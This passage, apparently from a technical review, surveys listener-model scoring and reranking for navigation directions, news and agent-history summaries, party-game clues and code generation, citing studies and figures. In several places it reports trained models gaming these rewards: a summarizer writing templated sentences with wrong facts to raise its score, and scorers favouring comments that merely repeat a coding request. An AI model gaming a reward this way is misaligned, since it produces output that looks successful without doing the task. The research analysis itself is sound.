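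A second check compared the model's scores with human success on generated directions alone, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was between 0.22 and 0.27. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.25 means that the two rankings put about 63 pairs in 100 in the same order. The averaged results of three model followers that tried to walk the routes predicted human success about as well, while BLEU did no better than chance.

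Those figures concern individual texts. Neither the compatibility model nor the model followers reliably ranked whole systems. There were only nine systems, and they included writing styles absent from the models' training data. The plausible range for the compatibility model ran from −0.17 to 0.50, so it might not have ranked better systems higher at all. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues suggest using their model as a training reward, but its scores are so loosely connected to human success that a speaker could raise them considerably without becoming easier to follow.

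### Good candidates and a poor judge

A reranking system can fail because none of its candidates is good or because its listener picks the wrong one. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2023), in *Define, Evaluate, and Improve Task-Oriented Cognitive Capabilities for Instruction Generation Models*, devised a way to distinguish these failures. Their method also covers speakers that have no listener, by using the speaker's own probability for a text as the listener's score.

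They tested three speakers on R2R: a fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sequence-to-sequence networks, an LSTM and a Transformer. In the first test, they added a human-written instruction to the candidates and let the speaker choose by its own probabilities. In the second, the speaker generated 11 candidates and a person ranked them. The first change should help more if the speaker's main problem is generating good candidates, and the second if it is choosing among them.

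The human followers attempted 75 routes for each version. The first four columns below show how closely their paths matched the intended ones, where 100 is a perfect match. The last column gives the percentage who stopped within three metres of the goal, before and after the researchers added a group of ten model listeners.

| Speaker | Alone | Human text added | Person ranks | Ten listeners rank | Reached goal |
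|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37.7 | 44.4 | 72.9 | 43.4 | 36.0 → 46.7 |
| LSTM | 45.3 | 46.5 | 76.2 | 56.4 | 49.3 → 54.7 |
| Transformer | 49.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 54.7 → 52.0 |

Human-written directions scored 71.0 on the path measure. Directions that a person chose from the speakers' own candidates scored slightly higher, so the candidates usually included good directions that the speakers failed to select. The first test alone could not have established this, since its gains might have been small because the speakers gave the human text a low probability and did not select it.

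Using a single model follower as the listener lowered the path score for two of the three speakers, by 5.5 points for the LSTM and 3.2 for the Transformer. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé then trained ten followers on different random subsets of the data. All ten carried out every candidate instruction in simulation, and a candidate's score was the average match between their paths and the intended one, so a near miss earned partial credit.

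The ten-listener group in the table improved the path score for all three speakers. A second group, built from a different kind of follower, raised the Transformer's score to 57.3, closing 36 per cent of the gap to the human-written directions. Averaging over several listeners also helped with the coloured shapes in the previous section, where it reduced the reward for nonsense.

The effect on reaching the goal was less consistent. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé report a gain of 11 percentage points in success, but that was for GPT-2, the weakest speaker. The Transformer, the best speaker to begin with, fell from 41 successful routes to 39. A difference of two routes could easily be due to chance, especially since only one person followed each text.

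They trace the remaining shortfall to the listeners' training data. All the training directions were human-written, but a listener in a reranking system has to judge machine-written ones. When people and one of the model followers read the same human-written directions, the match between their paths scored 65. On the three speakers' texts, the score was between 40 and 52. Part of this drop may be unrelated to training, since vague or faulty directions could send any two readers different ways. Measuring that would require several people to follow each text.

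This study doesn't report word counts either, but in all three of its printed examples, the listeners chose a longer text than the speaker produced alone. The directions grew from 12 words to 13, from 15 to 19 and from 16 to 33. In the first example, "stop at the bottom of the stairs" became "wait by the dining room table and chairs", which is where the route ended. The researchers picked these examples to show the method succeeding, so they don't establish the average change in length.

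### Choosing what to mention

The Marky-mT5 system came much closer to human performance without using a listener score. In *Less is More*, Wang, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier generators failed because they took in the full panorama at every point along the route. People mention only a small fraction of what is visible, and a network given the whole view can learn false associations and describe objects that aren't there.

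Marky-mT5 therefore starts with a detector that picks out landmarks, about one for each panorama. A language model then writes the directions from pictures of these landmarks and the turns between them. To train the detector, Wang, Montgomery and colleagues used Room-across-Room (RxR), a larger collection in which people spoke their directions while moving along the route. RxR records where the speakers were looking at each word, which let the researchers automatically match 971,000 landmark phrases to parts of the images.

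People then followed directions for 783 R2R routes in unfamiliar buildings.

| Source of directions | Average words | Reached goal (%) | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, trained on R2R | 24.6 | 42.0 | 54.2 |
| Speaker-Follower, trained on RxR | 61.8 | 57.8 | 67.5 |
| Marky-mT5, no detected landmarks | 57.5 | 64.9 | 72.5 |
| Marky-mT5, detected landmarks | 58.2 | 70.8 | 70.1 |
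| People | 25.6 | 74.9 | 52.2 |

More than half of the improvement from 42 to 71 per cent came with the change of training data, which also made the directions two and a half times as long. The new data differed in other ways too, so the extra length may not explain the gain. The next 13 points came without any increase in length. Part of that gain came with the new design even when the only landmark was the view towards the next point on the route, and the detected landmarks added another six points.

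Human writers did slightly better than Marky-mT5 with fewer than half as many words, and their readers finished about 18 seconds sooner. The 54-word human directions in the earlier test had led to almost the same success rate as these 26-word ones, 75.1 per cent. The two tests used different routes and followers, but there is no sign that the longer human texts helped. The "less" in the paper's title refers to the images the generator receives, and the instructions it wrote were long.

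The gap between Marky-mT5 and human writers was larger on the longer RxR routes, where people succeeded 61.5 per cent of the time with Marky-mT5's directions and 78.4 per cent with human directions. The directions were similar in length, at 71 and 76 words. A leading model follower had nearly the same success rate with both, at 55.7 and 56.5 per cent. Used as a listener model, it would have rated the two sources as nearly equal.

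Word overlap also understated how well some instructions worked. When Marky-mT5 used landmarks from its own detector instead of those derived from human directions, BLEU fell from 13.4 to 5.8 because the text mentioned different objects, but human success fell by less than two points.

Wang, Montgomery and colleagues point out that Marky-mT5 can write "leave the room" when the room has several exits, because it doesn't take the surroundings into account. A listener model that assigned some probability to each exit would score that sentence poorly, so landmark selection and listener scoring could complement each other.

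### Tests from 2026

Some newer generators still learn from word overlap. In *VTInstructor*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a generator to write directions from first-person video, using a reward that combines BLEU with three similar measures. They acknowledge that this does not directly reward successful navigation, but running a follower during training would have taken too many resources.

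A single model follower reached the goal 63.3 per cent of the time with VTInstructor's finished directions, 61.6 per cent with human-written ones, and between 21.7 and 48.6 per cent with directions from general-purpose models. Yang and colleagues caution that one follower can't show that their system outperforms people. The general-purpose models' low scores need the same caution, because the follower may cope badly with an unfamiliar style. In a separate check, three people rated how easily someone could follow directions for 50 videos of real interiors. VTInstructor scored 4.35 out of 5 and GPT-5.4 scored 2.29, but nobody tried to walk the routes.

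In *Navig-AI-tion* (Lystbæk, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), twelve participants walked outdoor routes of 550 to 650 metres, following spoken directions. One version used the ordinary audio from Google Maps. In another, a vision-language model used a photograph taken from the walker's position to reword the directions around landmarks. A third version added a sound that seemed to come from the direction of the next turn whenever the walker faced the wrong way.

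Landmark wording alone did not keep participants on the route better than Google Maps did, and on one route it led to more wrong turns. The version with added sound led to the fewest wrong turns. Participants nevertheless preferred the landmark wording, and nine of the twelve ranked Google Maps last. They liked distinctive landmarks but found common ones confusing, as when the system told them to turn at a tree in a park full of trees. Like a caption that fits every picture in a set, that instruction didn't single out its target, and the system had no listener model to detect the problem. With only twelve participants, the comparisons on single routes are tentative.

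Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, tested a listener score on people, although they used it to rank human-written texts rather than to generate new ones. Fifty people wrote 1,200 explanations of how to reach a hidden treasure on 24 grid maps. A language model translates each explanation into a plan, and a simulated agent that can see only its immediate surroundings tries to carry it out. The score rises when the agent reaches the treasure and falls with longer paths and with each new translation the agent needs, but it does not penalize longer explanations.

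For each map, Zhou and colleagues selected explanations with high, medium and low listener scores, and 150 new participants navigated with them. Each step up in score category shortened people's paths by about 3.7 moves. A separate group rated how helpful the explanations were. On any one map, ratings rose by 38 points from the lowest listener score to the highest, but differed by less than one point between the longest text and the shortest.

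The writers adjusted length to the risk of getting lost. They wrote much longer explanations for maps with many corridors and dead ends, where a mistake has worse consequences (correlation 0.73). Length was almost unrelated to the distance to the treasure (correlation 0.08).

Explanations that people rated highly but the simulated listener often failed with averaged 35.1 words, while those that worked well for the listener but got lower ratings averaged 16.8. The longer explanations more often spelled out the number of steps, which raters may have taken as a sign of care. For the simulated listener, each extra step was another chance to go wrong. A listener that carries out each step correctly 95 per cent of the time would complete four steps in a row 81 per cent of the time, but twelve only 54 per cent.

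In the example with the three pins, an extra true adjective made the noisy listener more certain, but an extra instruction can make a simulated walker less likely to arrive. A speaker that used the simulated walker to choose its text would therefore tend towards shorter explanations than the ones people rate most highly. It is less clear whether people would also find their way better with the longer explanations, because the raters could see the map and were not looking for the treasure themselves.

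## Summaries judged by whether a reader can rebuild the source

The listener models in the last two sections picked a picture from a few candidates or carried out actions in a small world. A news summary could come from any article, so the listener has no short list to choose from. *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation* (Shen, Fried and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to use a listener score for this kind of writing. In one, a model predicts the source from the text. The other makes up a distractor and checks that the text fits the true source better than the distractor.

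### Predicting the source from the text

One task was to describe a restaurant from a list of up to eight attributes, such as price and type of food. The base speaker often left some attributes out, although nearly all the human descriptions it had learned from covered the whole list. The other task used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. An existing system selected the important sentences of an article, and a base speaker then rewrote each one more briefly.

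The listener, which they call a reconstructor, learns from the same data in reverse. For restaurants, it reads a description and gives a probability to each possible value of each attribute. The recovery score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the right values. For news, it reads a rewritten sentence and gives a probability to the original one. The system then reranks the base speaker's candidates by

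score(o) = L(i | o)^w × S0(o | i)^(1 − w)

where i is the input, o the output and w the listener weight. This is the weighted score from the first section without the logarithms. Shen and colleagues set w to 0.4 for restaurants and 0.9 for news.

Slides by Shen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a café called Fitzbillies. From "Fitzbillies is a cheap coffee shop", the listener recovers the name, type and price but not the food. Adding the word "English" lets it recover all four. Suppose the listener gives English food a probability of 0.2 without that word and 0.95 with it. At a listener weight of 0.4, the longer sentence scores higher as long as the base speaker gives it a probability no more than about 2.8 times lower than the shorter one's. At a weight of 0.9, the probability could be a million times lower and the longer sentence would still score higher, so the base speaker does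 very little to limit length in the news task.

Although nobody has to list the possible restaurants, there are at most a few hundred thousand combinations of attributes. Each attribute has only a handful of values, apart from the name and a nearby landmark, which the system handles with placeholders. Once a description makes every attribute clear, the product is close to 1 and more words can't raise it much.

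### Making up a distractor

The other method needs no separate listener. It takes over the step-by-step reasoning that Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts had used for image captions, this time one word at a time, and derives the listener from the base speaker by Bayes' rule:

L(i | text so far) ∝ S0(text so far | i) × p(i)

S1(next word | i) ∝ L(i | text so far plus that word)^α × S0(next word | i, text so far)

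Here p(i) is the probability the listener currently assigns to the true input. It starts at 0.5, with the other 0.5 on the distractor, and changes with each word. The exponent α sets the listener's weight, and was 0.2 for restaurants and 1 for news.

For a restaurant, the system makes the distractor as different from the input as possible by removing every attribute the input has and filling in the missing ones with their most common values. The full entry for Fitzbillies has seven attributes, so its distractor has just one, a location near Burger King. For a news sentence, the distractor is the sentence selected just before it from the same article, which should discourage repetition between neighbouring summary sentences.

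With only two possibilities, extra detail soon adds little to the score. Suppose the base speaker is 100 times more likely to write "English" for the true restaurant than for the distractor. That word raises the listener's belief in the true restaurant from 0.5 to 0.99, a gain of 0.68 on the log scale. If "cheap" has the same 100-to-1 ratio, adding it gains only another 0.01. With the reconstructor, by contrast, a text scores lower for every attribute that can't be recovered from it.

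### More attributes and longer descriptions

This may be why the reconstructor improved coverage more than the distractor method did. Coverage is the share of cases in which the output contained an attribute's exact value. The reconstructor raised it for all six attributes that Shen and colleagues measured, while the distractor method raised it for four, usually by less.

They also tried distractors that differed from the input in only one attribute. Masking the food raised its coverage from 88 to 100 per cent, and masking the price range raised its coverage from 91 to 98 per cent. But the control was imprecise. Masking the food also lowered coverage of family-friendliness from 50 to 45 per cent, and masking family-friendliness raised coverage of the customer rating as much as masking the rating itself did. Exact matching misses paraphrases, such as "near the river" for "riverside", so the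 true coverage was probably higher throughout.

Shen and colleagues give no average lengths, but in their printed example the listener score made the text much longer. The base speaker describes Fitzbillies in 11 words and omits the food, price and rating. The reconstructor method uses 26 words and the distractor method 30, and both include all seven attributes. The human description also includes all seven, in 24 words, so the longer texts mostly add details that a person would have included anyway.

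The table shows some of the scores from three automatic measures, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR. The second row shows the scores for two base speakers combined, as a check that the reconstructor's gain doesn't come merely from using two models.

| System | Restaurants, BLEU | Restaurants, ROUGE-L | News, ROUGE-1 | News, METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base speaker | 66.5 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 20.4 |
| Two base speakers | 65.9 | 69.6 | 40.8 | 19.9 |
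| Reconstructor | 68.6 | 70.8 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Distractor | 67.8 | 69.4 | 41.4 | 21.7 |

The gains on news are small. The largest, in METEOR, may partly reflect length, since METEOR weights covering the reference more heavily than leaving out surplus words. The selected sentences scored 24.7 on METEOR without any rewriting, higher than any of the rewritten summaries. No people evaluated the texts from either task, and the researchers tuned the listener weight and α on the same kinds of overlap score. In their conclusion, they suggest adding a learned cost of communication to balance saying too little against saying too much.

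### Why a document leaves room for another sentence

In the news task, the listener score affected only how the system rewrote each sentence. Another model had already selected which sentences to include and how many. A score that requires the listener to rebuild the whole article affects summary length very differently.

Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, measured how much a summary helps a language model predict the source text. They had the language model GPT-2 predict a short article about a whale's record migration, and added up the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens. The total was 580 when GPT-2 read nothing beforehand, 482 when it first read a good 15-word summary, and 52 when it first read the article itself.

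The summary therefore gained 98 of the 528 points available, or 19 per cent, leaving 430. In the three-pin example, a penalty of 0.1 per word left room for at most two more words. Here the same penalty would leave room for up to 4,300 more, many times the length of the article.

The difference comes from what the listener has to choose between. With three pins, one or two words rule out the other two. With an article, the alternatives are every other text that could have been written, and the listener can get each detail wrong. A sentence about the whale's name helps the listener predict the tokens that mention the name but does little for those about the previous record. Adding a sentence about the record would help with those, and so on through the article. The gains shrink when a new sentence overlaps with earlier ones, but they run out only when the summary holds nearly everything in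 the source. Much of the score also depends on the article's exact wording, which a summary isn't supposed to preserve.

Egan and colleagues found that longer summaries tended to score higher, as expected, among 1,700 machine-written news summaries. Their two versions of the score had correlations of 0.54 and 0.43 with length, compared with 0.21 for experts' ratings of relevance. But when they ranked the 17 summarizing systems, the score agreed with the experts on relevance much better than length did (rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.66, against 0.16). Nonsense can also easily score some points. A garbled sentence about the whale, with words from the article in the wrong roles, still scored 40 of the 528 points.

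According to Egan and colleagues, the idea began in 1998, when Hovy and Lin proposed having people guess a document letter by letter, with the document itself, a summary of it or nothing to help them. The summary reduced the number of guesses, but guessing without help sometimes took more than three hours, so the test was too slow to use widely.

In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) turned a simpler version into a listener reward. They blanked out the 15 most distinctive words of a news article wherever they appeared and had a model fill the blanks using the summary. The reward was the share of blanks filled correctly, minus the share the model could fill without a summary, plus a smaller term for fluency. For one article about cancelled summits in Chile, the trained summarizers scored 0.22 with a limit of 10 words, 0.33 with 24 and 0.39 with 45. The score kept rising up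 to the longest limit, but by less per extra word.

The fixed limits kept this reward from producing endless summaries, but it led to other faults. During training, one model learned to write only sentences of the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filling in names from the article and often getting the facts wrong. Laban and colleagues added penalties for such templates, for repetition and for unfinished sentences. The finished system's summaries had a slightly higher recovery score than human summaries (0.404 against 0.392) and were shorter, averaging 47 words against 58.5. Yet when the first author checked 200 of the system's summaries, 24 per cent contradicted the article, compared with 11 per cent for one of the two older systems in the check and 31 per cent for the other.

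### Rebuilding an agent's history

AI agents that search the web or write code build up long records of their actions and the results. Reading the whole record at every step takes a lot of computation, so many systems replace the older part with a summary. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a listener reward to train a small, 2-billion-parameter model to write these summaries.

For each training example, the summarizer summarizes an old stretch of history. The training program then cuts that stretch into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them. A larger model, which does not change during training, reads the summary, the visible blocks and the recent history, and tries to rebuild the hidden blocks. Another language model compares each rebuilt block with the original. It scores recall, the share of the original content that the rebuilt block recovers, and precision,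 the share of the rebuilt content that the original supports.

Hiding half of the blocks gave better results than hiding 25 or 75 per cent. With 25 per cent hidden, the listener could work out much of the missing content from the blocks it could still see, so the summary mattered less. With 75 per cent hidden, rebuilding was probably too hard to give a clear signal. Because the score depends on content, the summary doesn't have to preserve the source's exact wording, as it would to raise GPT-2's probabilities.

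Precision gives some protection against invented content, because a false statement lowers the score if the listener copies it into a rebuilt block. But the score does not fall if the listener ignores the statement, or if the statement concerns a block that was visible all along. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, another system for summarizing text as it arrives, point out that reconstruction has this weakness in general, since adding false claims to true ones need not make the source harder to rebuild. They therefore also score the opposite direction, checking whether each token of the summary becomes more probable once a model has read the source.

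The evidence that this helps is mixed. When Jeong and colleagues removed that term, the share of contradicted claims rose from 4.3 to 6.5 per cent in summaries of conversations, but fell from 1.1 to 0.6 per cent in summaries of scientific papers.

### Where the length cost changes the choice

Zhang and colleagues expected reconstruction alone to favour overly long summaries that keep most of the history, so they subtracted a length cost:

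Q(S) = the average of precision + recall over the hidden blocks

R(S) = Q(S) − λ × |S| / Lmax

Q ranges from 0 to 2. |S| is the length of the summary, Lmax is the maximum length allowed, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In an example with invented numbers, two summaries of the same history each have a limit of 2,000 tokens. The short one has 400 tokens, a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.50, so its Q is 1.20. The long one has 1,600 tokens and the same precision, but a recall of 0.58, so its Q is 1.28.

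| λ | Reward, 400 tokens | Reward, 1,600 tokens | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.198 | 1.272 | Long |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 1.20 | Long |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 1.12 | Short |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.88 | Short |

The choice changes at a λ of about 0.13. Below that, 1,200 extra tokens are worth an extra 0.08 of recall.

Zhang and colleagues tested the values of λ in the table, and 0.1 worked best. At that setting, even a summary that fills the whole limit loses only 0.1 in reward, so the length penalty matters mainly when summaries recover about the same amount of the history. Training amplifies the penalty in those cases, because it compares eight summaries of the same history and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If all eight recover the history equally well, length alone determines which ones are reinforced.

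Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the agent's score from 0.48 to 0.45 on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, and from 0.47 to 0.38 on LongMemEval-S, which asks questions about long past conversations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the summarizer discarding useful information. With λ at 0.01, they found the summaries needlessly long and the results worse than at 0.1. They don't report summary lengths for these comparisons, so it isn't clear how many tokens each setting saved.

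A length penalty of this form always favours the shorter of two equally informative summaries. Another option is to reward closeness to a target length. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), which doesn't use a reconstruction reward, takes this approach after early trials produced summaries up to five times the target length. Its length reward is 1 at the target, 0.61 at half the target and 0.37 at twice the target, so it also discourages summaries that are too short.

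### Better memories that were also longer

The table compares SumOne with other ways of shortening the history. "Kept" is the length of the summaries as a percentage of the text they replaced. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems, and the score is the share the agent solves. CoMem, another trained summarizer, learns from the behaviour of an agent that uses its summaries.

| Method | DeepSearchQA score | Kept (%) | SWE-bench solved (%) | Kept (%) |
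|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| SumOne | 0.48 | 10 | 59 | 31 |
| Agent's own summary | 0.44 | 9 | 56 | 26 |
| CoMem | 0.32 | 12 | 57 | 28 |
| Same small model, untrained | 0.29 | 8 | 51 | 23 |

With SumOne, the agent performed nearly as well as with the full history, at about a quarter of the cost or less. The loss was much larger on LongMemEval-S, where the score fell from 0.77 with the full history to 0.47. An agent can often finish a task without a particular detail, or look it up again, but answering a question about that detail requires having it.

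Even with a length penalty, SumOne's summaries were longer than those of the same model before training. They kept about a quarter more of the history on DeepSearchQA, a third more on SWE-bench and nearly twice as much on LongMemEval-S (11 per cent against 6). The LongMemEval-S comparison is the cleanest because the summarizers work from the same conversations, while an agent's history depends on what it did after earlier summaries.

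Some of SumOne's advantage may therefore come from length. Among the methods that shorten the history, the more a method kept on SWE-bench, the more problems the agent solved. Length can't be the whole explanation, since CoMem kept the most on DeepSearchQA and did much worse. The reconstruction reward also worked better than a judge model's direct rating of each summary when Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with the same length penalty. At what they describe as comparable compression, the model scored 0.48 on DeepSearchQA and 0.47 on LongMemEval-S with the reconstruction reward, against 0.41 and 0.36 with the judge's rating.

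The summaries also worked for readers other than the listener used in training. Zhang and colleagues gave the same summarizer to agents built on four other models, including GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On both tasks, each agent did better with SumOne's summaries than with its own. The coloured-shapes speaker with the large vocabulary had failed a similar test. The study tested SumOne's summaries only with language models, not with people.

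### Asking for answers instead of the source

There is less pressure to write at length if the listener has to recover only a few facts. A system can arrange this by reranking summaries for one reader's question, or by rewarding a caption for the questions it helps answer. *MaxIM* mainly rewards a summary for how well a model can use it alone to predict the answers to questions about a paper. Jeong and colleagues set a fixed length limit but do not penalise length within it. On a test that deducts points for wrong guesses, the summaries scored 34.3 per cent with a limit of 100 tokens, 66.4 with 500 and 67.0 with 800, so raising the limit from 500 to 800 made almost no difference.

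Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, apply the same kind of reward to teaching. One language model reads a student's past answers and describes what the student knows. Another reads only that description and predicts whether the student will get further questions right. Their general formula includes a penalty for long descriptions, but in the main training experiment they rewarded only the accuracy of the predictions on 20 new questions. For one real student, the second model got two of four predictions wrong when the description was limited to 128 tokens, and all four right when the limit was 256 or 512.

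A description can reach the maximum reward if a reader can use it to recover twenty right-or-wrong answers, so it can leave out other things about the student, including what a teacher would most want to know. In a test with simulated students, training made the predictions more accurate, but the descriptions got no better at identifying the students' specific misconceptions.

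## Reranking a large language model's clues and summaries

Most rerankers described so far needed a speaker and a listener trained for one task. A large language model can serve as both if the prompt is changed. This makes the method easy to apply, but the listener may then make the same mistakes as the speaker. *On the Same Wavelength?* tests the approach with a party game and has people guess from the resulting clues.

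### Clues for a point on a scale

In the game Wavelength, one player sees a scale between two opposites and a target number on it from 0 to 100, and gives a word or short phrase as a clue. The other player sees the scale and the clue and guesses the number. One person's clue for 70 on a scale from hot to cold was "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.3. The researchers took 50 scales from the published game and set two targets on each. They recruited 708 people to write clues for these 100 problems or guess the targets from the clues.

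To build a pragmatic speaker, the researchers prompt a language model for 32 clues, then prompt it as a listener with the scale and one clue at a time. If they can access the model's probabilities, they read off the probability of each answer from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Otherwise they estimate these probabilities from 32 sampled guesses. The chance of choosing a clue is proportional to its probability under the base speaker multiplied by the listener's probability for the target.

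The base speaker either gives a clue straight away ("direct") or reasons step by step first. The researchers tested each version with and without the listener, and compared the four resulting methods across 13 models, from small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The table shows an example with a target of 60 on a scale from short to long. The clues and the guesses, each an average over five people, come from the study. The probabilities are invented and leave out the other candidates.

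| Clue | Base speaker | Listener, for 60 | Product | Chance of selection | People's average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jeans | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 84.4 |
| novella | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.60 | 49.0 |
| Hollywood movie | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 59.0 |

In the study, Qwen3 32B answered "jeans" when prompted directly and "novella" when the listener's score was included. "Hollywood movie", a person's clue, has the best listener score in the example but loses to "novella" because the base speaker gives it one-sixth the probability. It would outscore "novella" only at a listener weight above about 0.82, and the study used 0.5. The researchers gave every clue the same penalty, whatever its length, so length affects the choice only through the base speaker's probability.

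The recovery score also gives no credit for near misses. A clue scores no higher when the remaining guesses are 55 and 65 than when they are 0 and 100, even though the researchers judge clues by how far the average guess is from the target.

### A listener that overrates its own choices

The next table shows that distance (lower is better) for Qwen3 32B's clues and for human ones. Each row has a different judge making the guesses.

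| Judge | Direct | Direct + listener | Step by step | Step by step + listener | Human clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

Adding the listener helped more than step-by-step reasoning did with every judge, but it helped less when the judges were people than when they were models. For direct clues, the listener cut the error by 47 per cent with Qwen3 as the judge, 35 per cent with Llama3 and 23 per cent with people. Qwen3 did better with the language model's best clues than with human ones, while people did better with the human clues.

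The human clues were a strong standard because they had also been selected. For each problem, the researchers collected five clues from participants and added one of their own. They had 15 people guess from each clue and kept the one that worked best. These clues, chosen from six by human listeners, produced better results than clues chosen from 32 by a model.

This happened even though the models' guesses resembled people's. On the human-written clues, the average guesses of the best model in each family correlated above 0.9 with people's. But people had already found those clues clear, whereas a reranker selects clues that its own listener model scores highly, including some that the model misreads. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 32 further improved the results for the best models, as judged by Qwen3, but nobody checked whether the larger pool helped people.

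The models' guesses also varied less than people's, so a model may give similar guesses for a clue that divides human listeners. Averaging people's guesses can hide this disagreement. If half guess 20 and half guess 100, the average exactly matches a target of 60.

The study provides little evidence about length, since clues have only a few words and it gives no average. In the three problems whose clues it prints, reranking with the listener replaced two of the one-word direct clues with two-word clues, for example "mnemonic" with "password tip". It also replaced all three step-by-step clues, but with clues of the same length.

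### Summaries for a reader with a question

A summary can grow much longer than a clue, and scoring it by how well a listener can reconstruct the source keeps rewarding added detail. Spinoso-Di Piano and Cheung (2024), in *Does This Summary Answer My Question?*, argue that such a listener is an unrealistic model of a reader, because a good summary leaves out unimportant material. They study query-focused summaries, which people request with a question in mind, and score each summary by whether a reader could answer the question from it.

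Llama 3 first reads the full document and answers a question about it. Asked whether the film *A Wrinkle in Time* is worth watching, for example, it answered that it is. A summarizer then produces ten candidate summaries. Llama 3 reads each summary with the question but without the document, and the summary's recovery score is the probability Llama 3 gives to its earlier answer. This score therefore measures agreement with Llama 3's reading of the document, even if that reading is wrong. The system combines the recovery score with the summarizer's own probability for the summary, using a listener weight as before.

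Spinoso-Di Piano and Cheung tested the method on news editorials, meeting transcripts and short stories. The summarizers were Llama 3 and BART, an older and smaller model that they had fine-tuned for each collection. The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries, for one of their sampling settings. The last column gives the score for always choosing the best of the ten candidates.

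| Texts and summarizer | Random choice | Summarizer's probability | Answer score | Both | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editorials, BART | 34.4 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 34.3 | 39.3 |
| Editorials, Llama 3 | 31.2 | 29.1 | 30.8 | 33.1 | 35.4 |
| Meetings, BART | 38.5 | 38.2 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| Meetings, Llama 3 | 30.2 | 27.1 | 29.7 | 32.5 | 35.5 |
| Stories, BART | 37.6 | 33.1 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 42.1 |
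| Stories, Llama 3 | 39.4 | 39.8 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 43.8 |

Only Llama 3 on editorials and meetings shows clear gains over random choice. There, the combined score closes a little under half the gap between a random and a perfect choice. The other differences are small or negative. Some of the small gains may be luck, because the combined column uses the best of 23 weights, apparently chosen on the same summaries used for evaluation.

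When used alone, the answer score did worse than random choice in all six rows. This is unsurprising, since a one-line reply to the question could score very highly without summarizing anything. Combining the answer score with the summarizer's probability and the probability of rebuilding the source gave the best results most often, in 39 per cent of cases across all datasets, summarizers, sampling settings and measures. The combination of just the first two came first in 26 per cent.

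Spinoso-Di Piano and Cheung suggest that asking the listener for an answer favours more concise summaries than asking it to rebuild the source. They give no word counts and rely on a trained model's ratings of conciseness. For Llama 3's summaries of short stories, sampled at a high temperature to make them varied, the average rating was 0.24 when summaries were chosen at random or by the answer score, and 0.14 when they were chosen by the source score alone. Grammar ratings also fell, from 0.70 to 0.42, so the source score was probably favouring garbled texts as well as overloaded ones.

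For meeting summaries, adding the answer score to Llama 3's own probability raised ROUGE-1 from 27.1 to 32.5 but left METEOR, which gives more weight to coverage, at 33.4. The summaries may have become shorter while covering the same points, which would produce this pattern. But in the one setting where the paper reports conciseness ratings, the two methods were rated nearly the same.

Neither score includes a length cost. *GLIMPSE* (2024), which uses RSA to pick out informative opinions from scholarly reviews, has a cost term in its formula but notes that this term is usually set to zero. Spinoso-Di Piano and Cheung did not have people read the summaries, and they acknowledge that word overlap may not reflect how well a summary serves its reader.

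### Programs that are too short

In program generation, reranking by probability alone can favour text that is too short, and a listener can correct this. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, sample programs for a written request and rank them by

P(program | request) × P(request | program)

The first factor comes from the "Coder", the base speaker. The second comes from the "Reviewer", a listener that reads the program and assigns a probability to the request. Both are the same language model, given the request and program in different orders.

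Suppose an empty function has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.05, which gives it a probability of 0.0025. A correct program has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.85, which gives it a probability of about 0.0015. The Coder ranks the empty function higher, even though every token of the correct program is far more predictable. If the request is 1,000 times more probable given the correct program than given the empty function, the product of the two probabilities is about 600 times higher for the correct program.

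Averaging the log probability per token also removes the advantage of short programs, but it overcorrects. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 50 on separate lines soon becomes so predictable that, at a probability of 0.98 per token, it would beat the correct program. Zhang and colleagues found both biases in practice. With either version of the Coder score, accuracy fell as they sampled more programs, because a bad program with a high score was more likely to be among them.

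They then added three kinds of useless program to the candidates. The Coder favoured functions containing only a return statement, the per-token version favoured programs that printed 50 numbers, and the Reviewer favoured functions containing only a comment that repeated the request. Repeating the request makes it very easy to recover, so a listener score alone can reward text that doesn't carry it out. Multiplying the Coder and Reviewer scores reduced all three biases.

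For the main tests, the researchers removed trivial and repetitive programs, stripped comments and discarded programs that crashed. The listener still improved the best result in 43 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. This table shows the percentage of Python problems the largest Codex model solved on two of the datasets.

| Method of choosing | HumanEval | MBPP, cleaned version |
|---|---|---|
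| Random | 49.2 | 58.8 |
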